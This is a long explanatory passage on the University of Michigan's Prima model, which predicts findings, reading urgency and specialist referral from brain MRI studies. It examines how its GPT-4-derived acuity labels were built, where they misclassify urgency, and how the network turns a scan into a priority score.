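# Prima's prediction of treatment urgency from brain MRI

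## How brain MRIs are read, and what Prima is

Prima is an AI model from the University of Michigan that uses a patient's full brain MRI study to predict which abnormalities are present, how urgently a radiologist should read the scan, and which kind of specialist the patient should see. MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to picture soft tissue, and doctors rely on it to look for strokes, tumors, infections, multiple sclerosis and many other brain diseases. In *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained Prima on two decades of scans from the university's health system and tested it on another year of scans from the same system.

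Prima's urgency prediction concerns the period after a brain MRI is taken and before a radiologist reads it.

### From the order to the specialist

A brain MRI begins with an order from a doctor, such as a family doctor whose patient has had headaches for a month or an emergency physician whose patient suddenly cannot lift one arm. The doctor writes a line or two about the reason and marks how soon the patient needs the scan. The radiology department then chooses which sequences to run. A sequence is a series of images acquired with settings that make certain tissues or lesions stand out. For example, a diffusion-weighted sequence highlights a recent stroke, and a T1-weighted sequence taken after an injection of contrast agent highlights many tumors. All the sequences from one session make up an MRI study. Studies in Michigan's training set average about 25 sequences and 1,600 images.

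A technologist runs the scanner and sends the finished study to the hospital's image archive. The study then joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist to read them. When its turn comes, a radiologist, ideally one who specializes in the nervous system (a neuroradiologist), scrolls through the sequences, compares them with any older scans and dictates a report. At a teaching hospital, a trainee often drafts the report, and a senior radiologist corrects and signs it. The report goes to the clinician who ordered the scan, who then decides whether to reassure the patient, order more tests, prescribe treatment, or refer the patient to a neurologist or neurosurgeon.

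A radiologist who finds an emergency, such as a large bleed, calls right away instead of waiting for the signed report. Sometimes the technologist notices something alarming at the console and calls the radiologist over. Otherwise, nobody can tell an outpatient scan with a dangerous finding from a harmless one in the queue until someone opens it.

### How hospitals already rank scans

Triage means sorting cases so that staff deal with the most urgent first. Radiology departments were doing this long before AI, and they usually sort by the status of the order. Emergency scans go first, generally followed by scans of inpatients (people already in a hospital bed) and then outpatient scans, unless the ordering clinician has marked one as urgent. Within each group, the oldest scan tends to go first. Details differ between hospitals, and many also split the queue by body part or subspecialty.

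Order status works reasonably well because a patient's location is a fair guide to how sick the patient is. But the clinician sets it before anyone has seen the images. An outpatient with a month of headaches may have a subdural hematoma, a collection of blood pressing on the brain from outside, and that scan still waits among the routine ones while a normal scan from the emergency department goes to the front. An urgency score computed from the images could correct such mismatches. Most of any benefit would have to come from patients whose disease is more urgent than their order status suggests, because the score adds little when the status already matches what the images show.

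### Waiting times at Michigan

Turnaround time is the time from the scan until the radiologist's report is available to the referring clinician. It excludes the wait for a scanner appointment, which reading software can't shorten. Lyu and colleagues found that the average turnaround time at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, roughly tripled from a low of about 18 hours in 2012 to more than 2.25 days in 2024. The rise has been steady since 2019 and has coincided with growing demand. The number of MRIs in Michigan's archive has doubled about every six years over the past two decades. Lyu and colleagues estimate that about 100 million MRI studies are done worldwide each year, 20% to 30% of them for neurological disease.

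Waits are spread very unevenly around the average, with most reports arriving fairly soon and a minority arriving very late. The distribution's skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetrical distribution, is 5.25. The researchers also measured waiting in patient-days, so that one patient who waits ten days counts as much as ten patients who wait one day each. Waits longer than two days account for more than half of all patient-days.

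These figures give only limited information about how long urgent patients wait. The researchers measured the time to the final interpretation, even if the clinician had already received a phone call or a trainee's preliminary report. The average also combines emergency, inpatient and outpatient scans, so it could be 2.25 days even if a hospital read its emergency scans within an hour and its outpatients waited most of a week.

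Who ends up in the tail depends partly on where people live. Patients from sparsely populated areas were 2 to 5 times as likely as urban patients to wait seven days for a report, and the gap was widest for Northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula, the remote northern part of the state. The day of the scan mattered too. Patients scanned at a weekend were twice as likely to wait three or more days, and holiday scans also ran late. (The text of the paper has "three or more days" and the legend of the corresponding figure has "exceeding 2 days", which come to the same thing if one counts in whole days.)

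These multiples are odds ratios, which overstate the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 5 in 100 urban patients wait a week, an odds ratio of 5 means that about 21 in 100 rural patients do, roughly four times as many. If 20 in 100 urban patients wait a week, the same odds ratio means that about 56 in 100 rural patients do, less than three times as many. The researchers also compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't adjust for other differences between them. Rural patients in Michigan's records may more often be outpatients who traveled in for a planned scan, in which case part of the rural gap comes from outpatient scans waiting longer to be read. Lyu and colleagues list the complexity of the study, radiologists' workload and the need for a specialist reader among the things that lengthen turnaround.

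### What Prima is

To build the training set, Lyu and colleagues searched Michigan's archive for every MRI of the head, brain, orbits, face or neck up to May 30, 2023, and found 279,908 studies. They excluded 56,502 that had no radiology report, 1,744 with fewer than two usable sequences and 515 with corrupted data, which left 221,147 studies from more than 170,000 patients. About 40% of the remaining studies show no significant abnormality. The exclusions removed about a fifth of the search results, although the university's press release says Prima learned from every MRI since the archive went digital.

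The missing reports mattered because the reports were the teaching material. Prima is a vision language model, a system that relates images to text, and its training task was to match scans to the reports that radiologists had written about them. The method, contrastive language-image pre-training or CLIP, comes from work on photographs and their captions. For Prima it runs as follows:

1. Software cuts each sequence into small three-dimensional blocks and compresses each block into a short list of numbers.
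2. A neural network combines the blocks of one sequence into a summary of that sequence. It also receives the sequence's name, since the same shade of gray means different things under different scanner settings.
3. A second network combines the sequence summaries into one long list of numbers, a vector, that stands for the whole study.
4. A language model turns the matching report into a vector too.
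5. Training adjusts the networks until the vector of each scan lies closer to the vector of its own report than to those of the other reports in the batch.

Before training, the researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to reduce each report to a list of its main findings. When they tried full-length reports, the networks matched pairs by a radiologist's habits of wording and learned little about the brain. The researchers also showed the networks abnormal studies four times as often, because normal reports are hard to tell apart.

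The result is a general-purpose encoder that turns a scan into a vector. The encoder mostly picks up on what radiologists thought worth writing down. Training took about 50 days on eight graphics processors. The finished model takes under 3 seconds per study on a single processor, and the researchers ran the whole test year through it in about 75 minutes.

Lyu and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained prediction heads on top of it. A prediction head is a small neural network that performs a single task with the larger network's output. They built three kinds for clinical use:

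- **Diagnosis.** One head predicts the presence or absence of 52 radiologic findings, from brain metastases to Chiari malformations. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, supplied the yes-or-no labels by reading the reports.
- **Worklist priority.** Another head sorts each study into one of three acuity levels, normal, medium or high, whose labels the researchers derived from the diagnoses in the report. The output also yields a priority score between 0 and 1.
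- **Referral.** A further head predicts which neurology or neurosurgery subspecialty should see the patient. Newly diagnosed multiple sclerosis, for example, should lead to a neuroimmunologist.

All three predictions would arrive right after the patient leaves the scanner, before a radiologist has opened the study. The computation takes three seconds, but a clinician who needs a signed report still has to wait for a radiologist to read the scan. Prima could shorten that wait for some patients by moving them up the queue, but the patients they overtake would wait longer.

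### Publication history

Lyu and colleagues released every version of the paper under the title *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*. They posted the first preprint on Research Square on February 7, 2025. They posted a second on arXiv on September 23, 2025, and revised it on December 16. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final article on February 6, 2026.

The first preprint described the test as "prospective", which in medicine suggests a study set up in advance to follow patients as they come in. The test did cover new patients, everyone who had a brain MRI in the system between June 2023 and May 2024. But the December revision dropped "prospective" from its abstract, and its methods section describes the study as an "offline" analysis of existing records. Prima's output did not reorder anyone's worklist, so the study did not measure turnaround time with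 Prima in use.

Both preprint abstracts suggested that Prima could help reduce long turnaround times for low-resource populations. The journal abstract drops that suggestion but keeps the finding behind it, that Prima performs about equally well across groups of patients. The cut was sensible, because a model can detect disease equally well in rural and urban patients without making the rural patients' reports arrive any sooner. ScienceBlog's *AI Reads Brain Scans in Seconds With Near-Human Accuracy* makes a stronger claim than the preprints did, saying that Prima's speed "eliminates the systemic delays" that rural patients face.

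Prima is no longer Michigan's newest model of this kind. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) introduced a successor, NeuroVFM, that handles CT scans as well as MRI. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) draws on 961,683 Michigan studies, 421,457 of them MRIs.

### The "97.5% accuracy" headline

The best-known figure about Prima is probably its accuracy of up to 97.5%, which applies to detecting neurological conditions, not to predicting how urgently a patient needs treatment. Fromson, in the university's press release, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*, mentioned both abilities in one sentence, writing that the model "detected neurological conditions with up to 97.5% accuracy" and predicted urgency. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New AI-Powered Model Shows Promise in Reading and Diagnosing from Brain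 MRIs* (2026) reprinted the two claims together, and a quick reader could easily think that Prima judges urgency correctly 97.5% of the time. Iversen (2026), in *AI model from University of Michigan reads brain MR scans in seconds*, separated the claims and called the figure "diagnostic accuracy".

Fromson also does not explain what aspect of diagnosis the figure measures. One number in the paper rounds to it, the 97.53% of cases that Prima flagged in an outside collection of scans, apparently the glioma set of a public tumor benchmark called BraTS. If the figure comes from there, it is a sensitivity (the share of truly positive cases that a test flags) for one type of tumor. Every patient in that collection has a tumor, so the figure does not measure false alarms.

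The paper's main measure of diagnostic performance is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prima averaged 0.92 over the 52 diagnoses. News accounts, including ScienceBlog's, reported AUROC values as "accuracy", but the two can differ widely. For example, only 335 of the 221,147 training studies show a Dandy-Walker malformation, a rare defect of the cerebellum. A program that labeled every scan negative for that diagnosis would be right 99.8% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

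The paper's main result for urgency is a correlation of 0.69 between Prima's priority score and the acuity level that the researchers had assigned to each scan. This does not mean that Prima was correct 69% of the time.

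## What "urgent" meant in the study

Lyu and colleagues assigned the acuity levels by diagnosis. For instance, a scan counted as high acuity if the radiologist's report described a subdural hematoma, whether the patient needed surgery that night or had lived with the hematoma for months. No doctor judged how soon each scan needed reading, and the researchers did not look up how soon each patient received treatment.

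### Four kinds of urgency

Someone who calls a brain scan urgent can mean at least four things:

- Order urgency is how soon the clinician wanted the scan.
- Reading urgency is how soon a radiologist should look at the finished scan.
- Treatment urgency is how soon the patient needs treatment.
- Severity is how much harm the disease does or threatens to do, quickly or slowly.

A large fresh bleed in an emergency patient is urgent by any definition, but the urgency of many other scans is harder to judge. Glioblastoma, an aggressive tumor, is one of the most severe brain diseases, yet surgeons usually operate within days or weeks. A colloid cyst is benign and often harmless, but it can kill within hours if it suddenly blocks the flow of fluid through the brain.

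Reading urgency and treatment urgency are harder to tell apart. Reading urgency depends on how much the report would change what doctors do next. If a CT scan has already shown a hemorrhage and the surgeon is preparing to operate, the patient needs treatment immediately, but the formal report on an additional MRI may change nothing. If an emergency patient has sudden weakness that might be a stroke and the MRI shows no stroke, the patient doesn't need stroke treatment, but the doctors should still hear quickly so they can look for another cause.

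Most departments sort scans by order urgency. In the survey covered by Diagnostic Imaging's *New Survey Explores Radiologist and Neurologist Comfort Level with AI Triage*, 74% of respondents saw a need to improve the prioritization of brain MRIs, and 71% preferred AI-assisted triage to the current practice of reading scans in chronological order within each class of patient. But 61% had never used AI in clinical practice, so most respondents were judging AI triage without having tried it.

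Accounts of Prima switch between these meanings. The paper's main text describes the task as "worklist prioritization", which is reading urgency. The methods section calls the same labels acuity classes, and a figure caption calls them "severity scores". In the university's press release, Fromson wrote that Prima "predicted how urgently a patient required treatment" and that it could determine which cases should take higher priority. He gave hemorrhages and strokes as examples of conditions that need immediate attention. Healthcare Purchasing News repeated the claims about treatment and priority as if they were two results, but both describe the same result, since the paper has only one set of urgency labels.

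"Worklist prioritization" best describes the intended use. The labels record only how urgent a diagnosis usually is. They indicate reading urgency and treatment urgency fairly well for typical patients with that diagnosis, but poorly for atypical ones. The labels don't take order urgency into account.

### From a radiologist's report to an acuity level

The labeling started from the written report, not from the images:

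1. For each diagnosis, the researchers searched the reports for keywords. To count as a possible subdural hematoma, for example, a report had to contain both "subdural" and "hemat".
2. GPT-4 then read each report that passed the search, with a standard prompt that named the diagnosis, and answered yes or no.
3. The researchers did this for all 52 diagnoses, so each study ended up with 52 yes-or-no labels.
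4. They used a fixed table to convert the diagnoses into an acuity level of normal, medium or high. The same table links diagnoses to the specialists who treat them.

The 221,147 training studies each needed a label for 52 diagnoses, or about 11.5 million labels in total. The keyword search presumably marked most of them "no" automatically, which would have greatly reduced spending on GPT-4.

The arXiv version of the paper lists the table in its supplementary data as "Diagnosis-Referral-Priority mapping" but does not print it. The text gives only a few entries. Subdural hematomas are high priority, while arachnoid cysts (fluid-filled sacs that are usually harmless) and unremarkable scans are lower. A figure adds an example scan for each level. The normal example is a normal MRI, the high example is an acute to subacute subdural hematoma (up to a few weeks old), and the remaining example,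 evidently for medium, is cerebral small vessel disease.

Small vessel disease is a surprising example of medium urgency. It is gradual damage from narrowed small arteries, and it is very common in older people. Doctors mostly manage it by controlling blood pressure and other risk factors over years, so such a scan seldom needs to be read quickly. If the example is typical, "medium" means something like "abnormal, but not an emergency". The lowest level is also a little unclear, because it is "normal" in the text but "low" in the plot of Prima's scores. "Low" would be the better name if arachnoid cysts belong there too.

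Lyu and colleagues do not attach a time to any of the levels. "High" could mean that a radiologist should read the scan within ten minutes or by the end of the day. The missing times matter much less for sorting a worklist, where only the order counts, than for a claim about how soon a patient needs treatment.

Each study has one acuity level but may have many diagnoses, so the researchers also needed a rule for combining diagnoses of different urgency. The text doesn't give one. The examples below assume the obvious choice, which is to use the most urgent diagnosis, so a patient with an arachnoid cyst and a subdural hematoma counts as high.

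### How accurate GPT-4's labels were

Lyu and colleagues checked GPT-4 on five diagnoses, with 100 reports for each. An expert in neuroradiology, their co-author Anna-Katharina Meissner, labeled the same reports, and the researchers treated her answers as correct. The results were as follows:

| Diagnosis | Both yes | Expert yes, GPT-4 no | Expert no, GPT-4 yes | Both no | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
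| Ischemic stroke | 47 | 1 | 5 | 47 | 94% |
| Brain abscess | 30 | 2 | 2 | 66 | 96% |
| Arachnoid cyst | 66 | 7 | 0 | 27 | 93% |
| Meningioma | 79 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 93% |
| Chiari malformation | 23 | 0 | 6 | 71 | 94% |

The paper reports this average, 94.0 ± 1.1%, as GPT-4's accuracy. The ±1.1 is the standard deviation across the five diagnoses, so it measures how much the results varied between diagnoses, not the margin of error. The 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way for all 500 reports and closer to 5 for any single diagnosis.

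The paper calls this accuracy comparable to that of expert human annotators. That may well be true, but a comparison with one expert can't establish it. A second expert would have needed to label the same reports to show how often two experts disagree.

Meissner found a meningioma in 84 of the 100 reports checked for meningioma and an arachnoid cyst in 73 of the 100 checked for that diagnosis. These rates are far too high for a random sample of brain MRIs, so the researchers probably drew the reports from those that had already passed the keyword search. If so, the check tested how well GPT-4 read the reports but not whether the search had missed any. A search for "hemat" would miss a report that called a subdural hematoma a "subdural hemorrhage" or "SDH". The actual keyword list may have been longer than the example in the paper, though, and the separate label for intracranial hemorrhage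 might have caught some of these cases.

The five diagnoses also leave out much of what matters for urgency. Chiari malformations (in which part of the cerebellum sits too low in the skull), arachnoid cysts and meningiomas (usually benign tumors of the brain's lining) are rarely emergencies. None of the five is a hemorrhage, although subdural hematoma is the paper's example of high acuity. The stroke result also does not apply directly to the 52 diagnoses. According to the methods section, the check concerned acute ischemic stroke, but the 52 diagnoses include "large vessel stroke" and "lacunar stroke" (a small stroke deep in the brain). Neither name specifies that the stroke is recent, and radiologists often mention old ones.

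### How a wrong label becomes a wrong acuity level

A study's acuity level is that of its most urgent diagnosis, so a false yes can only raise the level and a false no can only lower it. Neither error changes the level if another diagnosis labeled yes is at least as urgent.

A false no from GPT-4 often doesn't change a study's urgency, because the patient has other urgent findings. For example, a patient with a large subdural hematoma may also have labels for intracranial hemorrhage, mass effect (pressure on the surrounding brain) and midline shift (displacement of the brain to one side). If GPT-4 misses the hematoma, any of these could keep the study at high urgency. A false no is dangerous when the patient has a single urgent finding, such as a small abscess that has not yet caused much swelling. GPT-4 missed 2 of the 32 abscesses in the check.

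A false positive is more serious, because a single one can cause a normal scan to be classified as high acuity. Of the 52 reports that GPT-4 labeled as ischemic stroke, 5 did not describe one, according to Meissner. If stroke counts as high acuity, roughly a tenth of the scans rated high only because of a stroke label may be misclassified, though this estimate is based on only five reports with false labels.

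Even rare errors add up over many diagnoses. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 52 diagnoses are high acuity and that each gets a false yes in one of every 1,000 normal scans. About 1.5% of normal scans would then count as high acuity, or about 1,300 of the roughly 88,000 training scans without a significant abnormality.

The labels can be wrong even when GPT-4 reads a report correctly, because radiologists also miss findings. Lyu and colleagues cite studies that put expert neuroradiologists' diagnostic accuracy at over 94%. If a radiologist overlooked a small bleed, the study has no label for it. The test would then count a high score from Prima as a mistake, even though the patient would have benefited from a second look.

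Scattered errors of this kind do limited harm. They partly cancel out across so many training studies, and in testing they tend to make Prima look slightly worse than it is. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If GPT-4 regularly labels old strokes as though they were new, Prima learns to give old strokes a high score. Those scores then count as correct in testing, because the test labels come from the same process.

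### Hard cases

Even perfect diagnosis labels would give some patients the wrong acuity level, because urgency depends on things that a diagnosis leaves out.

An elderly man has a persistent headache, and his MRI shows a small, old subdural hematoma, a thin layer of blood from a fall two months earlier. Doctors often just repeat the scan after a few weeks. A thick, fresh hematoma that is pushing the brain sideways may need surgery within hours. The study's list of 52 diagnoses has one label for both kinds of hematoma, so both scans count as high urgency.

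This label is plainly wrong about treatment for the man with the old blood, but it is defensible as a way to order the worklist. A subdural hematoma on an outpatient scan deserves an early look, which makes a few other patients wait slightly longer. Many other overestimates of urgency are defensible for the same reason, so the labels are better suited to ordering a worklist than to supporting the claims in the press release.

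**A known, stable metastasis.** To show how GPT-3.5 shortened reports for training, the paper gives the example of a 73-year-old man with lung cancer whose scan showed a "stable metastatic deposit" in the cerebellum. The shortened report includes the metastasis but not the word "stable", because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to remove comparisons with earlier scans. It also removed sizes.

Prima receives one study at a time, and a single scan can't show whether a tumor has grown. Keeping "stable" in the training text would have trained the model to guess how a scan compared with earlier ones it did not have. The Neurocritical Care Society's *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* (2026) lists the lack of automatic comparison over time among Prima's limitations.

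The acuity label loses the same information in another way. GPT-4 appears to have read the full reports, but it only had to answer whether a metastasis was present. The answer is yes for this man, and it would also be yes for a woman whose first sign of cancer is a brain metastasis. Her doctors need to hear about it soon, while his doctors expected the finding and can wait for the routine report. The table gives brain metastases a single level, which can't be right for both patients.

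Another case in the paper concerns a child with a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. An early scan showed mildly enlarged ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Later the shunt failed, the ventricles swelled and the child became confused, which is an emergency. "Ventriculomegaly", the term for enlarged ventricles, applies to both scans, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show which scan is urgent.

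The raw ventriculomegaly score from Prima's diagnosis head did rise between the two scans, from 1.11 to 5.50. Software could therefore compare a patient's scores over time and flag a sharp rise, even though the model processes only one study at a time. The acuity labels don't use such changes.

Surgeons often order an MRI within a day or two of removing a brain tumor to see whether any of it is left. Some blood and swelling around the cavity are normal at that point. A radiologist who knows about the operation will describe them as expected, but GPT-4 could still correctly answer yes for intracranial hemorrhage and cerebral edema. If either is classed as high acuity, the routine scan is counted as urgent.

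Three of the 52 diagnoses are signs of surgery: craniotomy (an opening made in the skull), resection cavity and catheter. The researchers could have used them to give scans taken soon after surgery a lower urgency level. That would be risky, because patients who have just had brain surgery are more likely than most to have a dangerous new bleed. Distinguishing such a bleed from the blood expected after surgery requires knowing how much blood there is, the patient's condition and often what the previous scan showed.

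If a patient in intensive care keeps having seizures but the MRI is normal, the scan has the lowest acuity under the study's definition. The patient still needs treatment at once, and the doctors may be waiting for the result to decide what to test for next. Order urgency is the better guide in this case. A hospital that replaced its existing categories with Prima's score would move this patient to the back of the queue. It could avoid this by using the score only to sort scans within each category.

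The 52 diagnoses leave out some urgent conditions. One is venous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot in the large veins that drain the brain. It can cause strokes and hemorrhages, and doctors usually treat it with blood thinners as soon as they find it. Meningitis and tears in the arteries that supply the brain are missing too.

If the clot has already caused a hemorrhage, the patient will probably get a label for that, and the scan may still be rated high urgency. The worse case is a patient who comes in early, with a headache and a clot but no damage yet, when treatment can do the most good. All 52 labels may then correctly be "no". The paper does not explain how the researchers handled abnormalities outside their list, but an urgency level based only on the 52 diagnoses would be the lowest. Prima would then be trained on such scans as examples of low urgency, and a low score for such a patient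 in the test year would count as correct.

### What should count as ground truth for urgency?

An ideal urgency label would measure how fast a patient's expected harm grows as the time between scan and report increases. Severity is how large that harm is. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, a patient with an untreatable tumor might have an expected harm of 90 whether the report takes one hour or 24. A patient with a small abscess might have an expected harm of 5 if the report takes one hour and 30 if it takes 24. The radiologist should read the scan of the patient with the abscess first, even though the tumor is more severe.

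Nobody can observe this slope for an individual, since each patient gets one report at one time. Any usable label is a stand-in for it, and each possible stand-in has different faults.

The reasons for using a diagnosis table are mostly practical. A doctor who spent one minute on each of the 221,147 training reports would need almost 3,700 hours, close to two years of full-time work. Lyu and colleagues say that labeling by hand isn't feasible at that scale, but with GPT-4 and a table they could label every study. A table gives the same diagnoses the same level every time, whereas two radiologists may disagree about how soon someone should read a scan, and one radiologist may answer differently on different days. The table is also easy to inspect and change. A hospital that disagreed with the level for brain metastases could edit that entry, recompute the labels and retrain the small prediction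 head without anyone rereading a report.

The table also doesn't reproduce a hospital's existing delays. Suppose the researchers had instead defined urgency by how soon patients got treatment. Michigan's rural patients wait longer for their reports, so their treatment may also start later. A model trained on those times could learn that the same disease is less urgent in patients from the Upper Peninsula.

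Time to treatment has other faults as a label. Treatment sometimes starts before the MRI, and a patient who declines surgery or is too ill for it would look non-urgent. But the label would cover conditions that a fixed list leaves out. A patient with venous sinus thrombosis who starts blood thinners an hour after the scan would look urgent even if the condition wasn't on the list. The label would also separate fresh subdural hematomas from old ones, since only the fresh ones lead to an operation that night.

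Outcomes such as death or disability within 90 days are probably the worst labels for urgency, even though they are what everyone ultimately cares about, because they mostly measure severity. The patient with the untreatable tumor would get a high label. The patient with the abscess would get a low one if doctors caught it in time, because successful emergency treatment would prevent the outcome that marks a case as urgent.

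The remaining option is clinicians' judgment. A neuroradiologist who sees the images, the reason for the scan and the earlier studies can consider the details that decide the hard cases: the age of the blood, whether the tumor has grown, and what was done in recent surgery. Labeling takes specialists' time, and they will sometimes disagree, but both problems are manageable if the labels are only for testing. Three specialists who each reviewed the same 1,000 scans, at two minutes per scan, would need 100 hours in total. Their disagreements would also be informative, because a model can't be expected to agree with the experts more closely than they agree with one another.

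The table was a sensible way to label the training set, but it is much weaker as the only standard for the test, because predictions that repeat the table's errors count as correct. Lyu and colleagues had an expert check GPT-4's reading of 500 reports, but the paper describes no similar check of the acuity levels. Urgency ratings from specialists for even a few hundred test scans would have shown how often "high" meant that someone needed to read the scan soon.

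## How Prima turns a scan into a priority score

Prima's encoder, a large network, reduces the whole MRI study to 10,240 numbers. A small prediction head turns those numbers into three outputs, one for each acuity level. A final rule combines the three outputs into a priority score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained only the prediction head on the acuity labels, keeping the encoder frozen.

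### From images to 10,240 numbers

Software first converts every sequence to a common format by rescaling each image to 256 by 256 pixels and making the slices at least 4 millimeters thick. It then cuts each sequence into blocks 32 pixels wide, 32 pixels high and 4 slices deep, so a sequence of 40 slices yields 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 blocks.

A small network compresses each block's 4,096 brightness values into a token, a set of 256 numbers that the later networks process. Lyu and colleagues trained it alongside a second network that tries to rebuild the original block from the token. A closer match means the token has kept more detail. This training used no reports or diagnoses, so the compression does not prioritize signs of disease, but the rebuilt images look the same as the originals to the eye. Thickening the slices may lose more detail than the compression does. Some brain sequences have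 slices about 1 millimeter thick, and merging them into 4-millimeter slices could hide a very small bleed or stroke.

The software discards tokens from the dark background around the head. It gives each remaining token 30 extra numbers for the block's position and 3 for the direction of the slices.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes all the tokens of one sequence together. Each of its 15 layers updates every token with a weighted mix of information from the others, so the description of a bright spot on the left side of the brain can depend on whether the right side has one too. The transformer also receives the sequence's name and 20 extra tokens, called registers, which gather information about the whole sequence. It condenses the registers' final contents into 1,024 numbers that summarize the sequence.

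Another transformer, with four layers, combines the sequence summaries. It also receives the name of the study, such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST", and 10 registers of its own. The output for each register is 1,024 numbers, so 10,240 numbers represent the study.

For an average study in the training set, the data shrink roughly as follows:

| Stage | Numbers per study |
|---|---|
| Brightness values in the blocks | 59 million |
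| Tokens | 3.7 million |
| Sequence summaries | 26,000 |
| Study summary | 10,240 |
| Acuity outputs | 3 |
| Priority score | 1 |

Summarizing each sequence separately seems to help. When the researchers put all of a study's tokens into a single transformer instead, the average AUROC over the 52 diagnoses fell from 90.1% to 85.6%. They did not report the same comparison for urgency. During training, they left out random tokens and whole sequences, which should make Prima less dependent on any sequence that a hospital's protocol might not include.

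Freezing the encoder means the head takes less compute to train, but it also limits what the head can learn, because training on acuity labels can't recover details the encoder has discarded. Some of the encoder's known weaknesses involve urgent findings. In one patient, Prima found blood on the brain's surface on a contrast-enhanced T1-weighted sequence but struggled to find it on a T2* sequence, where fresh blood looks dark. It also located strokes poorly when a single sequence alternated between two kinds of diffusion image. The researchers found these problems by testing diagnoses on one sequence at a time, so in a full study another sequence may compensate for the weak one.

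### From 10,240 numbers to three probabilities

The prediction head is a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. It has three layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces three raw outputs, one each for normal, medium and high acuity.

A standard formula called softmax converts the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw outputs are N, M and H, the probability of high acuity is:

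p(high) = exp(H) / (exp(N) + exp(M) + exp(H))

The other two probabilities have exp(N) or exp(M) on top. Training then compares the probabilities with the scan's label through a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Lyu and colleagues used categorical cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct level:

loss = −ln p(correct level)

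Suppose the raw outputs for a scan are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The probabilities and possible losses are then:

| Acuity level | Raw output | Probability | Loss if this level is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| High | 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

If the label is high, the loss is small and training changes the weights only slightly. If the label is normal, the loss is large, and training shifts the weights so that similar scans get a higher probability of normal. The researchers kept the version of the head that did best on held-out validation scans.

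The diagnosis head used a different loss, which gave extra weight to positive cases of rare conditions. It counted each of the 335 scans with a Dandy-Walker malformation about 659 times as much as a scan without one. Lyu and colleagues describe no such weighting for acuity. Without it, the acuity head's probabilities should roughly reflect how common each level is among similar scans. This is useful for a score, but it means the head will rarely rate a rare level as the most likely one unless the images show clear evidence for it.

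The researchers could have skipped the acuity head and applied their table of diagnoses and acuity levels to the output of the diagnosis head. A radiologist could then have seen which diagnosis made a scan urgent. But false alarms would have accumulated across diagnoses, as GPT-4's labeling errors do. If the diagnosis head wrongly flagged each of 15 high-acuity diagnoses in 5% of normal scans, and these errors were independent, 54% of normal scans would be rated high-acuity. A head trained directly on the three levels avoids this problem because it uses all the evidence at once.

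### Losses that take the order into account

The acuity levels have an order, but categorical cross-entropy ignores it. Take a scan whose correct level is high and compare two predictions:

| Prediction | Normal | Medium | High | Cross-entropy | Binary ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly medium | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.71 |
| Mostly normal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.81 |

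Cross-entropy is the same for both predictions because it depends only on the probability of the correct level. But the mostly normal prediction is much worse for the patient, because a subdural hematoma rated normal could wait at the back of the queue, while one rated medium would still come ahead of the normal scans. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried two losses designed for ordered categories.

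The binary ordinal loss comes from a method that Jianlin Cheng, Zheng Wang and Gianluca Pollastri published in 2008. It replaces the choice among three levels with two yes-or-no questions, whether the scan is at least medium and whether it is high. For a high scan, both answers should be yes. The mostly medium prediction gives "at least medium" a probability of 0.90, so it is badly wrong only on the second question. The mostly normal prediction gives it 0.30 and is wrong on both questions, so its loss is larger.

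Ordinal metric learning trains a network on comparisons between examples. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work from their own lab for this method, on detecting how far a glioma, a type of brain tumor, has spread into surrounding tissue. In a common version, the network gives each scan a score and trains on pairs of scans from different acuity levels. If a high scan gets 1.2 and a medium scan gets 0.4, the pair is in the right order and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.17. This approach suits a worklist because it trains the network to sort. But the scores aren't probabilities, and someone has to choose cutoffs to turn them into acuity levels.

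The researchers compared the three losses using confusion matrices, which count how often scans of each level received each prediction. They found that cross-entropy gave the best results overall, though they don't define "overall".

Cross-entropy, the loss that ignores order, did best, probably because order helps most when training data are scarce and the head had more than 220,000 studies to learn from. If the head's probabilities are accurate, a hospital can still account for order later by deciding how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to overrate a harmless scan.

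The comparison may also have favored cross-entropy, because a confusion matrix measures how well a model assigns levels, which is what cross-entropy trains it to do. Ordinal metric learning might have ordered scans more accurately, but the researchers report a correlation only for Prima's final priority score.

### From three probabilities to one score

Lyu and colleagues plot a "normalized" priority score, but neither preprint explains how they calculated it from the head's three outputs. The exact rule may be in the code, for which the paper refers readers to GitHub. The MLiNS Laboratory, the Michigan neurosurgery group behind Prima, has a public Prima repository there.

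The choice of rule matters. For illustration, suppose the score is half the probability of medium plus the whole probability of high:

score = 0.5 × p(medium) + p(high)

A certainly normal scan then scores 0 and a certainly high one scores 1. The scan with probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 scores 0.82. This is a natural rule, since it places the three levels at equal distances, but it can produce a bad order. The following table compares it with a rule that gives medium a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5:

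| Scan | p(normal) | p(medium) | p(high) | Score, medium = 0.5 | Score, medium = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Equally likely to be normal or high | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probably normal, possibly high | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

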